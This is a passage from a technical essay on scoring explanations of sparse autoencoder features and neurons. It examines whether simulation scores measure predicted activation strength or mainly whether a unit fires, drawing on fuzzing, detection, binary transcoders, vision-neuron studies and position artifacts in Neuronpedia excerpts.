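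The ceiling depends on p and κ in the test text, which can be very different from their values in ordinary text. A top-and-random set contains a far higher share of firing tokens than ordinary text. If the five top fragments in Cunningham and colleagues' sets of 640 tokens contained three firing tokens each, p would be at least 2.3 per cent, which is at least five times the average rate in the 16,000-feature SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used. This increase hardly affects the ceiling, which varies little with p below a few per cent, but the change in κ can have a much larger effect.

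For the feature with exponential strengths, κ is 1 in ordinary text and a perfect firing prediction scores 0.71. If every firing token in the test text comes from the strongest 1 per cent of the feature's activations, the strengths differ little relative to their average, so κ drops to 0.18 and the same prediction scores 0.98. Predicting strength as well could then raise the score by at most about 0.02.

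Mixing top-activating and random passages can also widen the spread of activations. A unit that fires often will fire in the random passages too, usually weakly. If half of its firing tokens in the test text have an activation of 10 and the other half 1, κ is 0.82 and the ceiling, at a p of 2 per cent, is 0.77. A prediction can score higher by identifying the strong tokens, but this may only require recognising which passages are the top-activating ones. Sampling evenly across the feature's activation range, as Paulo and colleagues did, keeps more of the natural variation than taking the strongest passages.

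The excerpts on Neuronpedia, a public database of SAE features, are an extreme case. Chen examined the excerpts for 500 features of GPT-2 small. Each excerpt is 17 tokens long, and in 91.3 per cent of those where the feature activates, the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that always predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the other sixteen, whatever the explanation or text, has an average correlation of 0.732. On the first 50 features in the database, the rule scores 0.723, while Jev's graded predictions score 0.478 on 49 of the same features. A yes-or-no prediction can therefore easily beat a graded one if it has better information about where the unit fires.

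Chen also trained a small model on excerpts from 360 features to predict only whether the feature fires on each token. It scored 0.526 on 100 unseen features, although it was never trained on activation strengths. Its outputs are probabilities, so they are graded by its confidence that the feature fires rather than by how strongly it fires. Much of the 0.526 comes from how the excerpts were laid out, since a copy trained without explanations reached 0.438. The model with explanations scored only 0.193 on excerpts cut at random positions from ordinary text.

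### Fuzzing and detection

If the score depends mostly on whether a neuron fires, it makes sense to test that prediction directly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, introduced two methods for doing so, fuzzing and detection, in a July 2024 blog post, and Paulo and colleagues later developed them further. Both methods treat the explanation as a classifier and measure its precision and recall.

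According to the post, simulation can give a high score to an explanation that is too broad. Take a feature that fires on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation mentions only "stop", a simulator could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation. The formula for RP shows that the score depends on the test text. If one "stop" in ten follows "don't" or "won't", then in ordinary text the precision is 0.1 and the score is about a third of the ceiling. In a top-and-random set, the random passages rarely contain "stop", so the precision is close to 1 and the overly broad explanation scores about as well as the right one.

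In detection, the scorer model judges five whole passages at a time and doesn't have to find the token on which the feature fires. EleutherAI used 50 activating passages per feature, five from each tenth of its activation range, and 20 random passages without the feature.

Fuzzing adds that requirement to a limited extent, because the scorer judges whether the marks on individual tokens are correct. EleutherAI took 70 activating passages per feature, marked 50 correctly, and marked random tokens on which the feature was inactive in the other 20. In the version by Paulo and colleagues, a passage counts as correct only if every marked token fits the explanation.

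Paulo and colleagues' detection prompt includes an example with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position." A passage about tackles and guards gets a 1, and so does a passage about a tight end. They suggest using the scorer's probability for each answer to measure its certainty. This would give a graded number, but it would measure the scorer's confidence rather than activation strength.

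Quirke and colleagues score the yes-or-no answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), because features are silent far more often than they fire and plain accuracy can mislead. The simulation score of a rarely firing unit includes a similar factor, the geometric mean √(RP). If the simulation has no information about strength, its score is roughly √(RP) multiplied by the ceiling that κ sets, so it should rise and fall with a good yes-or-no measure such as F1.

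Fuzzing can also be too easy. In Neuronpedia's stored runs, activating excerpts nearly always have a mark on the middle token, and the wrongly marked ones almost never do. Chen tested a rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a mark. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the same items. The runs don't record the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the scoring code. With randomly placed marks on the incorrect items, the rule still scored 0.880. The language models showed no clear sign of using this shortcut, but the test for this had only 16 informative items per scorer. A high fuzzing score doesn't guarantee that the scorer could have found the firing tokens unaided.

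### Do the scores agree?

Paulo and colleagues scored 800 explanations of Gemma 2 9B features by simulation, fuzzing and detection. Simulation scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Paulo and colleagues say fuzzing is closer to simulation because both test on which tokens the feature's activation is non-zero, while detection tests only which passages contain the feature. EleutherAI had earlier reported a Pearson correlation of 0.61 between simulation scores and the average of fuzzing and detection scores.

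The explanation for one of their features, "URLs that contain query parameters" (the part of a web address that requests specific data), scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the marked text is either part of a URL or probably not a URL, so the scorer can answer correctly without identifying where in the URL the feature fires. The simulator has to identify which tokens in the URL the feature fires on.

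Predicting the wrong location is enough to produce a gap this large, so the gap doesn't show that simulation tests strength and fuzzing doesn't. Suppose a URL has 25 tokens, the feature fires on one of them, always at the same strength, and the simulator marks the whole URL. Its precision is 0.04, and its score can be no higher than √0.04, or 0.20. A yes-or-no simulator would fail in the same way. The three other disagreements between scoring methods that Paulo and colleagues discuss also concern the choice of token or passage. In one, the simulator predicted that a feature for words that indicate movement would fire on "waited", and missed its real activation in the phrase "to close down".

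The correlation of 0.75 between fuzzing and simulation scores doesn't show that simulation scores mostly measure yes-or-no prediction, though they may well do so. Each explanation gets one fuzzing score and one simulation score, and the correlation measures how similarly the two methods rank explanations. In the table of recall and precision, the simulation scores fall from 0.71 to 0.14 if the simulator's predictions contain no information about strength, and from 1.00 to 0.20 if they predict strength perfectly. The order is the same in both columns, so a fuzzing score that followed recall and precision perfectly would have a rank correlation of 1 with either. We should therefore expect strong agreement across explanations whether or not the predicted values contain information about strength.

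The differences between the fuzzing and simulation rankings don't show whether the simulator predicts firing strength either. Features with a larger κ get lower simulation scores even when the simulator predicts firing equally well, but κ doesn't affect fuzzing scores. The two scores also differ because of errors of location and noise from scoring each feature on a limited number of passages. Agreement with human ratings doesn't settle the question either. Ratings of 81 explanations had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.60 with simulation scores, but the raters used a four-point scale to judge whether an explanation fitted a text, not how strongly the feature fired. Testing whether a predicted 9 means stronger firing than a predicted 5 requires comparing tokens on which the same unit fires.

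## Whether real activation strengths have a describable meaning

A simulator can predict how strongly a unit fires only if the strength follows a pattern that words can express, such as "stronger for worse weather." Some patterns may exist only in the model's arithmetic, and a simulator could not predict those strengths even from an excellent explanation.

### Why one activation is stronger than another

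In the weather sentence, the invented feature had an activation of 8 on "hurricane", 4 on "wind" and 2 on "Drizzle". At least four things could produce numbers like these.

The feature might measure the intensity of a single concept, here the severity of the weather. "Drizzle" would then be a clear case of weather, but a mild one.

Activation strength might instead measure how well a token matches the concept. An SAE feature's activation is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's internal state, so it grows as that state aligns more closely with the feature's direction. "Hurricane" almost always means bad weather, while "wind" often means a harmless breeze, so "wind" would match the concept of bad weather less well.

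A feature can also respond to different concepts at different strengths. Suppose it fired at 6 to 10 on storms and at 1 to 3 on sports results. Its strength would then show which of the two was present. An explanation can describe this, but it has to include both concepts and which one gets the stronger response.

The last possibility is interference from other features. Suppose the model's internal state is a sum of directions d_j, one for each concept present, with strengths s_j. Leaving out the constant b_d, the feature's weighted sum, before ReLU removes negative values, is

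$$w_i\cdot x + b_i = s_i\,(w_i\cdot d_i) + \sum_{j\neq i} s_j\,(w_i\cdot d_j) + b_i$$

A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions cannot keep all their directions at right angles, so the sum over other concepts is rarely zero. If 50 other concepts are present at a strength of 1, with random overlaps of about 0.05, the sum is typically about 0.35 in either direction. That could account for most of an activation of 0.5 but very little of an activation of 8.

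These causes lead to different expectations about rank agreement on the tokens where the feature fires:

| What the strength reflects | What weak activations look like | Rank agreement if the explanation names only the main concept |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | Clear but mild cases | Positive if the simulator grades by severity, near zero if it grades by confidence |
| Degree of match | Borderline cases | Positive, even if the simulator grades only by confidence |
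| Switch between concepts | Clear cases of some other concept | Positive between the concepts, near zero within each |
| Interference | No pattern in the text | Near zero |

A simulator with no information about strength can therefore achieve positive rank agreement through confidence alone, as in the weather sentence. It can also do this on a feature that switches between concepts, by predicting a high value for storms and zero for everything else. A fuller explanation, such as "storms and sports results", could even lower rank agreement, because the simulator would find more of the firing tokens but have no basis for ranking storms higher.

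### Explanations fit weak activations less well

The usual evidence that strength has no clear meaning comes from scoring explanations separately at each level of activation. EleutherAI had language models explain 350 features from SAEs trained on GPT-2, and a person explain 35. It then tested the explanations on passages from each tenth of a feature's activation range. The explanations scored lower on weak activations. EleutherAI interprets this to mean that weak activations tend to be less related to the concept the SAE has recovered, especially in SAEs with fewer features. Paulo and colleagues saw the same drop on a larger model.

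If strength measured only intensity, accuracy should be about the same at every level, since a scorer looking for weather words should accept "drizzle" as readily as "hurricane". The drop in accuracy therefore suggests that intensity is not the only cause. The drop is consistent with the other three causes, but how much a better explanation could reduce it depends on the cause. If it comes from a switch between concepts, mentioning the weaker concept should remove it, but no change to the explanation can remove a drop caused by interference.

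Paulo and colleagues tried something close to this repair by changing which examples the explainer saw. When all the examples came from a feature's strongest activations, the median fuzzing score was 0.73 and the median detection score was 0.72. When the examples came evenly from the whole range, the scores rose to 0.77 and 0.74, and the drop in accuracy was less steep. Some weak activations must therefore have a describable pattern that the strongest examples don't reveal. But accuracy still fell, so the wider sample was only a partial repair. A test that needs less computation, which compares a numerical summary of the explanation with one of each passage, slightly favored the top examples, with a score of 0.70 against 0.68 for the whole range.

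When the explainer saw only the top-activating examples of one of their features, it described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it saw examples from the whole range of activations, it described words for separation together with "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the TV character. This wider explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the narrower one. The weaker activations presumably include "Buffy", which resembles "buffer" only in spelling. It would be hard to call "Buffy" a weaker form of the buffer concept, but a sentence can still describe what activates the feature. The wider explanation lists both groups without ranking them, so a simulator that read it would recognise more of the tokens the feature fires on but have less information about how strongly it fires on each.

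For the other feature, the top examples led to an explanation about food, often leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both tests. When the explainer was given examples from the whole range, it wrote about tokens near prepositions and articles instead, and the scores fell to 0.57 and 0.54, barely above chance. Most of the weak examples still fit the food explanation, but they were poor material for discovering it. If the paper used its standard test here, with 100 activating passages spread over the range and 100 non-activating ones, an accuracy of 0.89 requires the scorer to have matched at least 78 of the activating passages to the food explanation. Even if all its errors fell at the weak end, the explanation covered most of the range.

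If a scorer's accuracy drops as activations get weaker, its answers also rank passages by strength to some extent. Suppose it answers "yes" to 90 per cent of passages from the strongest tenth and 60 per cent from the weakest. If we draw one passage from each group and count ties as half, its answers rank the pair correctly 65 per cent of the time, even though it never estimated a strength. A steeper drop means a better ranking. The drop suggests that weak activations are poorly explained, but it is also evidence that passages with stronger activations tend to fit the explanation better.

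Some activations may follow a pattern outside the text the simulator reads. EleutherAI describes a feature of the model Pythia that fires on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common, and makes "her", "she" and "herself" more likely as the next word. Since a feature's direct effect on later layers is proportional to its activation, the activation strength could mean how hard the feature pushes the model towards a female pronoun. To predict that strength, a simulator would need an explanation about the next word, and would then have to guess what Pythia expected that word to be. Paulo and colleagues found that features with low fuzzing scores were slightly easier, on average, to explain by their effects on the output. Some of what looks like noise may therefore be explained by these effects, which the standard procedure doesn't cover.

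### Features that can only be on or off

If graded strengths are hard to explain, one option is to remove them. Quirke and colleagues trained networks whose features can only be 0 or 1. They worried that an SAE could pass on uninterpretable information through the exact strength of each feature, and that an explanation of only when a feature fires would miss this information.

They worked mainly with skip-transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, and the skip version adds a direct linear path from input to output. The non-binary version keeps only the k largest activations on each token, and the binary version then replaces every positive one with 1. A binary feature therefore contributes the same amount to the output every time it fires, whereas a non-binary feature contributes four times as much at an activation of 8 as at 2.

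This makes training difficult, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 is flat everywhere else, so its slope doesn't show which way to adjust the weights. Quirke and colleagues used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. They trained binary and ordinary versions of skip-transcoders and SAEs on the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2, for several values of k and with three random starts each. They also trained skip-transcoders on the 1.7-billion-parameter version at k = 32, with one random start. To compare the results, they had Llama 3.1 explain 100 features from each of four layers and classify 50 activating and 50 silent passages for each feature.

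On the small model, the binary skip-transcoders matched or beat the ordinary ones on fuzzing at every layer and every k, when each feature counted equally. But when they replaced the model's own MLP, which is their main purpose, they raised next-word prediction error more than the ordinary ones did.

The binary skip-transcoders' advantage on fuzzing often reversed when Quirke and colleagues weighted each feature by how often it fires. Equal weighting gives the expected score for a random feature, while frequency weighting is closer to the expected score for a random firing. With frequency weighting, a feature that fires on half of all tokens counts 500 times as much as one that fires on one token in a thousand. The binary skip-transcoders had more extremely common features, including one active on over half of all tokens, and these features tended to have low scores.

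The larger model did not show the reversal:

| Score on SmolLM2-1.7B (F1) | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, features count equally | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Detection, features count equally | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.702 | 0.670 |

This is weak evidence because it comes from a single random start, but it is from the larger of the two models, and the binary features still lead by 0.14 on weighted fuzzing.

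Another comparison is sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a concept from a small number of features. On the small model, the scores were:

| Layer | Ordinary | Binary | Ordinary, fine-tuned | Binary, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 69.1 | 64.0 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 | 60.4 | 67.8 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 66.4 | 68.9 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 |

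The paper's text describes the binary features as worse before fine-tuning and better after it, but its table shows them worse only at layer 0, at both stages. The training method may explain the layer 0 result, since a binary variant trained differently scored 69.5 there. Binary features are evidently still useful for recognising concepts, even though they discard strength. But the classifier only has to decide whether a concept is present, so features that also encode how much of it there is gain little in this comparison.

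### Does strength hide information?

If 32 features are active on a token and each has eight distinguishable strengths, the strengths can carry up to 96 bits that a list of the active features leaves out. The higher prediction error of the binary skip-transcoders suggests that the model uses some of this capacity. If variation in strength were pure noise, replacing it with a constant should have raised the error only slightly.

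Information lost when activations are forced to 0 or 1 can still be interpretable. A feature that measured the severity of weather, for example, would lose information that is easy to put into words. The very common features are better evidence that the lost information is hard to describe. Quirke and colleagues suggest that training moved the information that weak activations used to carry into these features, and they found one that fires on more than half of all tokens with no pattern they could interpret. If they are right, the information was already hard to describe before training moved it.

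Other explanations are possible. A binary feature contributes the same amount whenever it fires, so the network may need a few common features to adjust the overall size of its output. Such features would look meaningless in text even if the original strengths had been easy to describe. Binary SAEs were also difficult to train. They collapsed almost completely under the usual optimiser, and some of the networks had many features that never fired. Quirke and colleagues call their account a hypothesis, and results from the larger model give it little support.

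An ordinary feature from the small model shows what they hoped to remove. In the top 70 per cent of its activation range, it fires inside docstrings, the passages of documentation in Python code. Below that, it fires in a wide range of text that isn't code. Suppose a simulator gave a high value to docstrings and zero to everything else, and that docstrings made up exactly the strongest 70 per cent of firing tokens. Its Spearman correlation on the firing tokens would be 0.79, even though it couldn't tell a weak docstring activation from a strong one. The feature's actual explanation describes special characters and symbols used for comments, code blocks, mathematical operations and other things. It doesn't mention docstrings, so a simulator would have to infer the ranking from a list of uses that doesn't suggest one.

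Making a feature binary doesn't make its firing predictable either. One binary feature had perfect fuzzing and detection scores and an explanation about the verb "search" and its variants, yet it didn't fire on several instances of these words in the same passages. The scores didn't reflect this because, as with "stop", random passages seldom contain the word. An ordinary feature might have fired weakly on some of those instances. A binary feature either fires or doesn't, and the explanation doesn't help predict which.

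### Strength as the message

A small artificial task gives much more direct evidence that strength can have meaning. *Order by Scale* studies a transformer without MLP blocks that has to retain ordered information. The model stored a weighted sum of vectors, with the order in the relative weights, rather than using separate directions for, say, "cat in first place" and "cat in second place". In a made-up example, it might represent "cat dog" as 0.7 of the cat vector plus 0.3 of the dog vector, and "dog cat" as 0.3 of the cat vector plus 0.7 of the dog vector. If every positive weight became 1, the two pairs would have the same representation.

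*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) trains SAEs on this kind of model, trained to copy a pair of tokens in order, and finds features whose strength carries information about these weights. An SAE could instead have used a separate on-or-off feature for each order. One feature's activation has a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attends to the first token than to the second. For 98 per cent of the features in that SAE, the same correlation is below 0.004 in absolute value.

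A correlation of 0.807 could still mostly reflect whether the feature is active. A stronger test is to multiply the activation by a constant, which changes its strength but cannot activate an inactive feature. Doing this made the model swap the order of its output in 49.8 per cent of all cases, and in 77.8 per cent of those where the feature was active. Strength therefore affects the order of the output, at least at the sizes tested.

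The two percentages also imply that the feature was active in about 64 per cent of cases (0.498 / 0.778). This is much more often than a typical SAE feature in a language model, and closer to the very common binary features that Quirke and colleagues could not interpret. A reader would find little in common among the passages that activate such a feature, because most passages do and the pattern is in how strongly it fires. We don't know whether common features in real language models work this way, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for such mechanisms in large models to future work.

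Even in the toy model, a meaningful strength may be hard to simulate. How much a model attends to a token is internal to the model, and a simulator has only the text. To predict the strength, the simulator would need an explanation that tied it to something visible in the text, such as which token comes first. It would also need information about the other member of the pair. An explanation that covered only which tokens appear, even accurately, would not help predict this feature's strength.

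### Different birds at different strengths

Vision models offer evidence from networks trained on real data. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* first tests whether weak activations matter at all. The paper switches off each neuron of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measures how much the network's accuracy and prediction error change on each image. It then computes the share of a neuron's total effect that comes from the images activating it most:

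| Images with the highest activations | Average share of the neuron's effect |
|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 0.26% |
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

Strong activations matter more than average, but an explanation that fits only the tenth of images that activate the neuron most leaves out more than two thirds of what the neuron does. SAE features are inactive on most text, so the proportions could be very different for them.

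To see what neurons respond to at each activation strength, the paper divides the range from zero to a neuron's maximum into eight equal intervals and counts the kinds of image in each. Neuron 140 responds mostly to birds in every interval, but the kinds of bird differ between intervals. The explanation "birds" would identify much of what activates this neuron, but not which bird images activate it more strongly. An explanation that ranked the kinds of bird could predict some of that order. Part of the ranking may only reflect how closely photographers tend to frame each kind, since the activation is averaged over the whole image.

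Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so methods that look only at the highest activations miss the dogs. The paper explains the neuron with a weighted list of concepts, which begins 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. The simulator multiplies each concept's probability by its weight and adds the results. If the other concepts are absent, an image that certainly contains a snowmobile gets 2.78, and one that certainly contains a sled gets 1.97. The weights therefore show which concepts activate the neuron more strongly, which most one-sentence explanations leave out.

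The weights come from a regression on 70 per cent of the images. The method adds up to ten concepts, one at a time, from thousands of candidates, as long as each raises the correlation on a separate set of images by more than 0.02. It is then scored by the average correlation between simulated and real activations on images held back for testing. On this measure, CLIP-Dissect, which gives each neuron a single label, was the best of the earlier methods on every model.

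| Model | Single label (CLIP-Dissect) | Weighted list | Average number of concepts in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.377 | 4.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.221 | 0.437 | 4.3 |
| VGG-16 | 0.230 | 0.497 | 6.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.172 | 0.349 | 1.8 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.055 | 0.218 | 1.5 |

These large gains don't all come from describing strength. The lists for the last two models average fewer than two concepts but still score at least twice as high as the single labels. With so few concepts to rank, much of the gain on these models probably comes from choosing a concept that fits the whole activation range. On the other models, a longer list also covers more of the images that activate the neuron, which would help predict whether it fires at all. Scoring the same concepts with equal weights would show how much of the gain comes from the weights and how much from the extra concepts.

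Some of the gain also depends on the simulator. The model that selected the concepts and the one that simulated the neurons belong to the same family, SigLIP. With a simulator from another family, the weighted lists' score for ResNet-50 fell from 0.377 to 0.296, while the single labels' score fell only from 0.187 to 0.173. The lists were still clearly better, but they did less well on a test that puts the simulated activations into the network.

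Describing a neuron's whole activation range takes a longer explanation. An earlier method by Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) splits the range into five parts and explains each separately, but the paper objects that 15 interacting concepts per neuron are hard to understand. A weighted list is shorter, but it assumes that the effects of concepts add up, so it could not describe a neuron that fires strongly on dogs in snow and weakly on dogs or snow alone.

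### How training distorts strength

Even if a concept's strength has a clear meaning inside the model, an SAE may not report it accurately. In many SAEs, the training penalty that keeps features silent on most tokens also makes the remaining activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose a single feature is active, its direction has length 1 and its true strength is s. If the SAE reports f instead, the squared error of the rebuild is (s − f)², and a penalty with weight λ adds λf. Training minimises

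$$(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives f = s − λ/2, or f = 0 if s is less than λ/2. The SAE therefore subtracts the same amount from every activation and sets the weakest to zero.

If the true strengths are 2, 4 and 8 and shrinkage subtracts 1 from each, the SAE outputs 1, 3 and 7. The order is unchanged, but the strongest activation is now seven times the weakest instead of four times. Rescaled to a maximum of 10, the true values are 2.5, 5 and 10, while the SAE's values are 1.4, 4.3 and 10. A simulator that predicted the true proportions perfectly would therefore appear to overestimate the weaker activations. Shrinkage also increases the relative spread κ, here from 0.53 to 0.68, because it lowers the average but not the standard deviation. The higher κ lowers the score that a perfect yes-or-no prediction can get.

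Shrinkage affects rank agreement less than calibration, but it can still change the ranking. When several features with similar directions are active together, training can divide the activation among them differently on different tokens, so the amount subtracted is no longer constant. SAEs that keep only the k largest activations avoid this shrinkage because they don't need the penalty that causes it. However, they may keep a weak activation, such as 2, on one token and set it to zero on another where k other features are stronger. A single feature's explanation doesn't describe those other features, so a simulator can't predict which weak activations will be kept.

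## Measurements of graded against yes-or-no simulation

A simulator may have no information about how strongly a unit fires, even if that strength is easy to describe. The direct test is to keep the simulator, the explanations and the text the same and change only how finely the simulator can grade its answers. Chen comes closest to this test, with a side check in a paper mainly about flaws in test text.

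### Ten levels, four levels and two

Jev's predicted value is a weighted average over the levels of a rubric, and Chen wrote three rubrics for it. The two-level rubric has only "not the described thing" and "the described thing". The four-level rubric adds "weakly or indirectly related" below the clear cases and "the strongest possible instance of the description" above them. The ten-level rubric climbs from "nothing to do with the description" through "a moderate connection" and "a very strong, textbook instance" to the same top option. (Jev accepts at most ten options, so the usual scale from 0 to 10 lost a level.)

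Jev simulated the same 400 GPT-2 XL neurons with each rubric, using GPT-4's explanations and OpenAI's top-and-random text:

| Simulator | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Jev, 10 levels | 0.197 |
| Jev, 4 levels | 0.191 |
| Jev, 2 levels | about 0.179 |
| GPT-4's published predictions, 0 to 10 | 0.160 |
| Jev with shuffled explanations | 0.017 |

Jev's predictions scored higher with ten levels than with two on 258 of the 400 neurons. The average gain was 0.0186 with a standard error of 0.0024, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, at about a tenth of the score. Going from two levels to four produced about two thirds of the gain, and going from four to ten added only 0.006. Even with two levels, Jev outscored GPT-4's 0-to-10 predictions by 0.0187, so changing the simulator raised the score about as much as going from two levels to ten.

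The order reversed on 49 SAE features from GPT-2 small. The test passages here consisted of four Neuronpedia excerpts joined end to end, one to three of them from the feature in question and the rest from other features. Chen compared each version of the task with the four-level rubric:

| Version | Average correlation | Features on which it beat 4 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.502 | 28 of 49 |
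| 4 levels | 0.497 | |
| 10 levels | 0.476 | 17 of 49 |
| 10 bare numerals, with a key to their meaning | 0.463 | 13 of 49 |
| 2 levels, question gives only the token's position | 0.341 | 7 of 49 |
| 4 levels, question gives only the token's position | 0.335 | 8 of 49 |

The difference between ten levels and four is not significant after the Holm correction, which makes the test stricter to allow for five comparisons. The correction raises the p-value from 0.044 to 0.089. Two levels and four are indistinguishable, and the paper doesn't test ten directly against two on these features. The version with bare numerals did significantly worse than four levels, with a corrected p-value of 0.004. That version most resembles ordinary simulation, where the model outputs a number rather than choosing a description. All these differences look small beside the effect of leaving the token's text out of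 the question, which lowered the score by about 0.16.

The joined passages are poor test material. The strongest activations are at the centre of each excerpt, and a rule that marks those four centres without using the text scores 0.496, the same as the best rubric. Joining the excerpts also corrupted characters in 359 of the 392 passages. The result is some evidence that extra levels don't help on SAE features, but I wouldn't conclude that they do harm.

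Chen also had Jev score all 105 of Neuronpedia's explanations for these features with the two-level and ten-level rubrics, on both the stored excerpts and natural text. The same explanation scored best on both kinds of text for 36 of the 49 features with two levels and for 37 with ten, so the extra levels evidently did little to make the choice between explanations more consistent. The paper doesn't give the two-level rubric's average score on natural text, which would have allowed a cleaner comparison with the ten-level one.

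### A probability is already a graded number

The two-level rubric produces graded predictions even though its only levels are 0 and 1, because the average level is the probability of "the described thing", which can fall anywhere between them. In the weather sentence, suppose Jev gave "hurricane" a probability of 0.95, "wind" 0.7, "flooded" 0.6, "Drizzle" 0.4 and every other token 0. These invented values have a correlation of 0.85 with the real activations. Rounding each one to 0 or 1 lowers the correlation to 0.67. Both rubrics keep the simulator's confidence, so comparing them tests only what the wording about intensity adds.

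Even in that wording, the ten options rate how well the token fits the description, and none mentions how strongly a unit fires. A "textbook instance" is a typical case, which need not be an intense one, just as light drizzle is a good example of drizzle. The gain on neurons could therefore come from a finer judgement of fit, without any knowledge of how strongly they fire.

A stricter test would convert a simulator's stored predictions to yes or no at some cutoff and score both versions against the same activations. None of the studies cited so far appears to include this test. It would require no new model runs for the 400 neurons, because OpenAI released GPT-4's prediction for every token, and Chen reproduced the published scores from those files almost exactly. Choosing the best of many cutoffs on the same passages used for scoring would inflate the yes-or-no version's score, so the cutoff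 should be chosen on one half of the passages and the score computed on the other. Even if the graded version scored higher, the result would be ambiguous, because the cutoff removes information about the simulator's confidence as well as about firing strength.

Jev's results on fuzzing and detection give an idea of how much confidence alone can be worth. Chen scored its probabilities for 50 features in two ways, once as they stood, with AUROC, and once after a cutoff at 0.5, with balanced accuracy. For answers that are only yes or no, AUROC and balanced accuracy are the same number, so the two columns are directly comparable:

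| Task | Probabilities | Yes or no at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.949 | 0.797 |
| Detection | 0.893 | 0.803 |

The cutoff lowered the score by 0.15 on fuzzing and 0.09 on detection. A cutoff chosen for each feature would probably recover some of this, and the fuzzing items contain the marking patterns that make them too easy. But the correct answer in both tasks is yes or no, so the lost information cannot have been about firing strength. If thresholding lowered a simulation score by a similar amount, readers could easily mistake the drop for evidence that the simulator predicts strength.

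All the rubric results come from one author's preprint and one closed model. Jev's maker has not disclosed the model's architecture or training data, and OpenAI's neuron files have been public since 2023, so Jev may have trained on them. Two open models of the same type scored 0.012 and 0.000 on the 400 neurons, no better than they did with shuffled explanations. Chen planned to test a current language model but did not, so the only closed language model in the comparison is the 2023 version of GPT-4. A model that writes or scores digits might use a ten-point scale differently from one that chooses among descriptions.

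### Training on firing alone

Another way to measure how much graded information helps is to withhold it during training. If a model trained only on yes-or-no labels predicts real activations as well as one trained on activation strengths, the strengths can't have contributed much.

The small model that Chen trained on whether neurons fire is a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.526 with the raw activations, which shows that a simulator can reach a respectable correlation without being trained on activation strengths. However, a copy trained without explanations reached 0.438, most of that correlation.

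Chen's test of blanking out the explanation at test time may overstate how much the full model relied on it. The model kept only 12 per cent of its score, but its training had included no blank explanations, so the blank itself may have disrupted it. Giving it the wrong feature's explanation was a fairer control, and the model then kept 31 per cent. Jev kept 6 per cent when given the wrong feature's explanation.

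On natural text, the firing-trained model scored 0.193, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the original 0-to-10 read-out scored 0.194. The Llama model is some 350 times larger and could express strength, but it had no training on this SAE, while the firing-trained model had learned from 360 of the SAE's features. These advantages may have offset each other. Jev's ten-level predictions scored 0.331 on the same kind of text. The higher score could come from better knowledge of where the features fire, how strongly they fire, or both.

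A clean experiment would train two copies of a network on the same passages, one on activations from 0 to 10 and the other on those activations reduced to 0 or 1. Choi and colleagues have already done the graded half in their simulator's first round of training, which used about 105,000 passages with the real whole-number activation at every token. Repeating that round with yes-or-no labels and scoring both simulators against the original activations would show how much the first simulator learned from the activation strengths.

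### Position can pass for strength

Graded predictions can score well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In Neuronpedia's excerpts, the strongest activation is nearly always on the middle token, which carries on average 68 per cent of the feature's total activation in the first 50 features that Chen examined. A simulator whose predicted values rose towards the middle of every excerpt would appear to predict how strongly the feature fires, even if it were only following how the excerpts were cropped.

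To remove this cue, Chen ran GPT-2 small on ordinary web text and cut new windows of 64 tokens. For each feature, five windows contained an activation at a randomly chosen position and five came from random places in the text. Marking the middle token now scored 0.003. The best single position for all features, picked with hindsight, scored 0.015. Picking the best position separately for each feature, using the real activations, still scored 0.171, which shows how much a rule fitted to only ten windows can gain by chance.

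Jev's average score fell from 0.478 on the stored excerpts to 0.331 on the natural windows, and 44 of the 49 features scored lower. Besides differing in the position cue, the natural windows are longer, and half of them are random, compared with a fifth of the stored excerpts. The features kept roughly the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.732 between their scores on the two kinds of text. Scores on cropped excerpts may therefore be usable for ranking features even when the scores themselves are too high.

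The real activations can be wrong too. GPT-2 gives whichever token comes first an abnormally large internal state. The SAE's training text began with a special start token, so without that token the SAE's activation on the first real token is wrong. When Chen left the start token out, the first real token received a median of 84 per cent of the SAE's activation, and the recomputed activations had a median correlation of only 0.082 with Neuronpedia's. Adding the start token back raised the median correlation to 0.978. This kind of error harms a test of strength more than a yes-or-no test, because a single huge value can dominate a passage's Pearson correlation but counts as only one wrong label in a yes-or-no comparison.

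### Passages or tokens?

In top-and-random sets, a simulator can raise its score by distinguishing passages that contain strong activations from those that contain few or none. If the weather sentence were scored together with ten tokens of unrelated text on which the feature is silent, a simulator that predicted 1 for every token of the sentence and 0 for all the others would score 0.36. It could do this from the subject of the sentence alone, without identifying which tokens the feature fires on.

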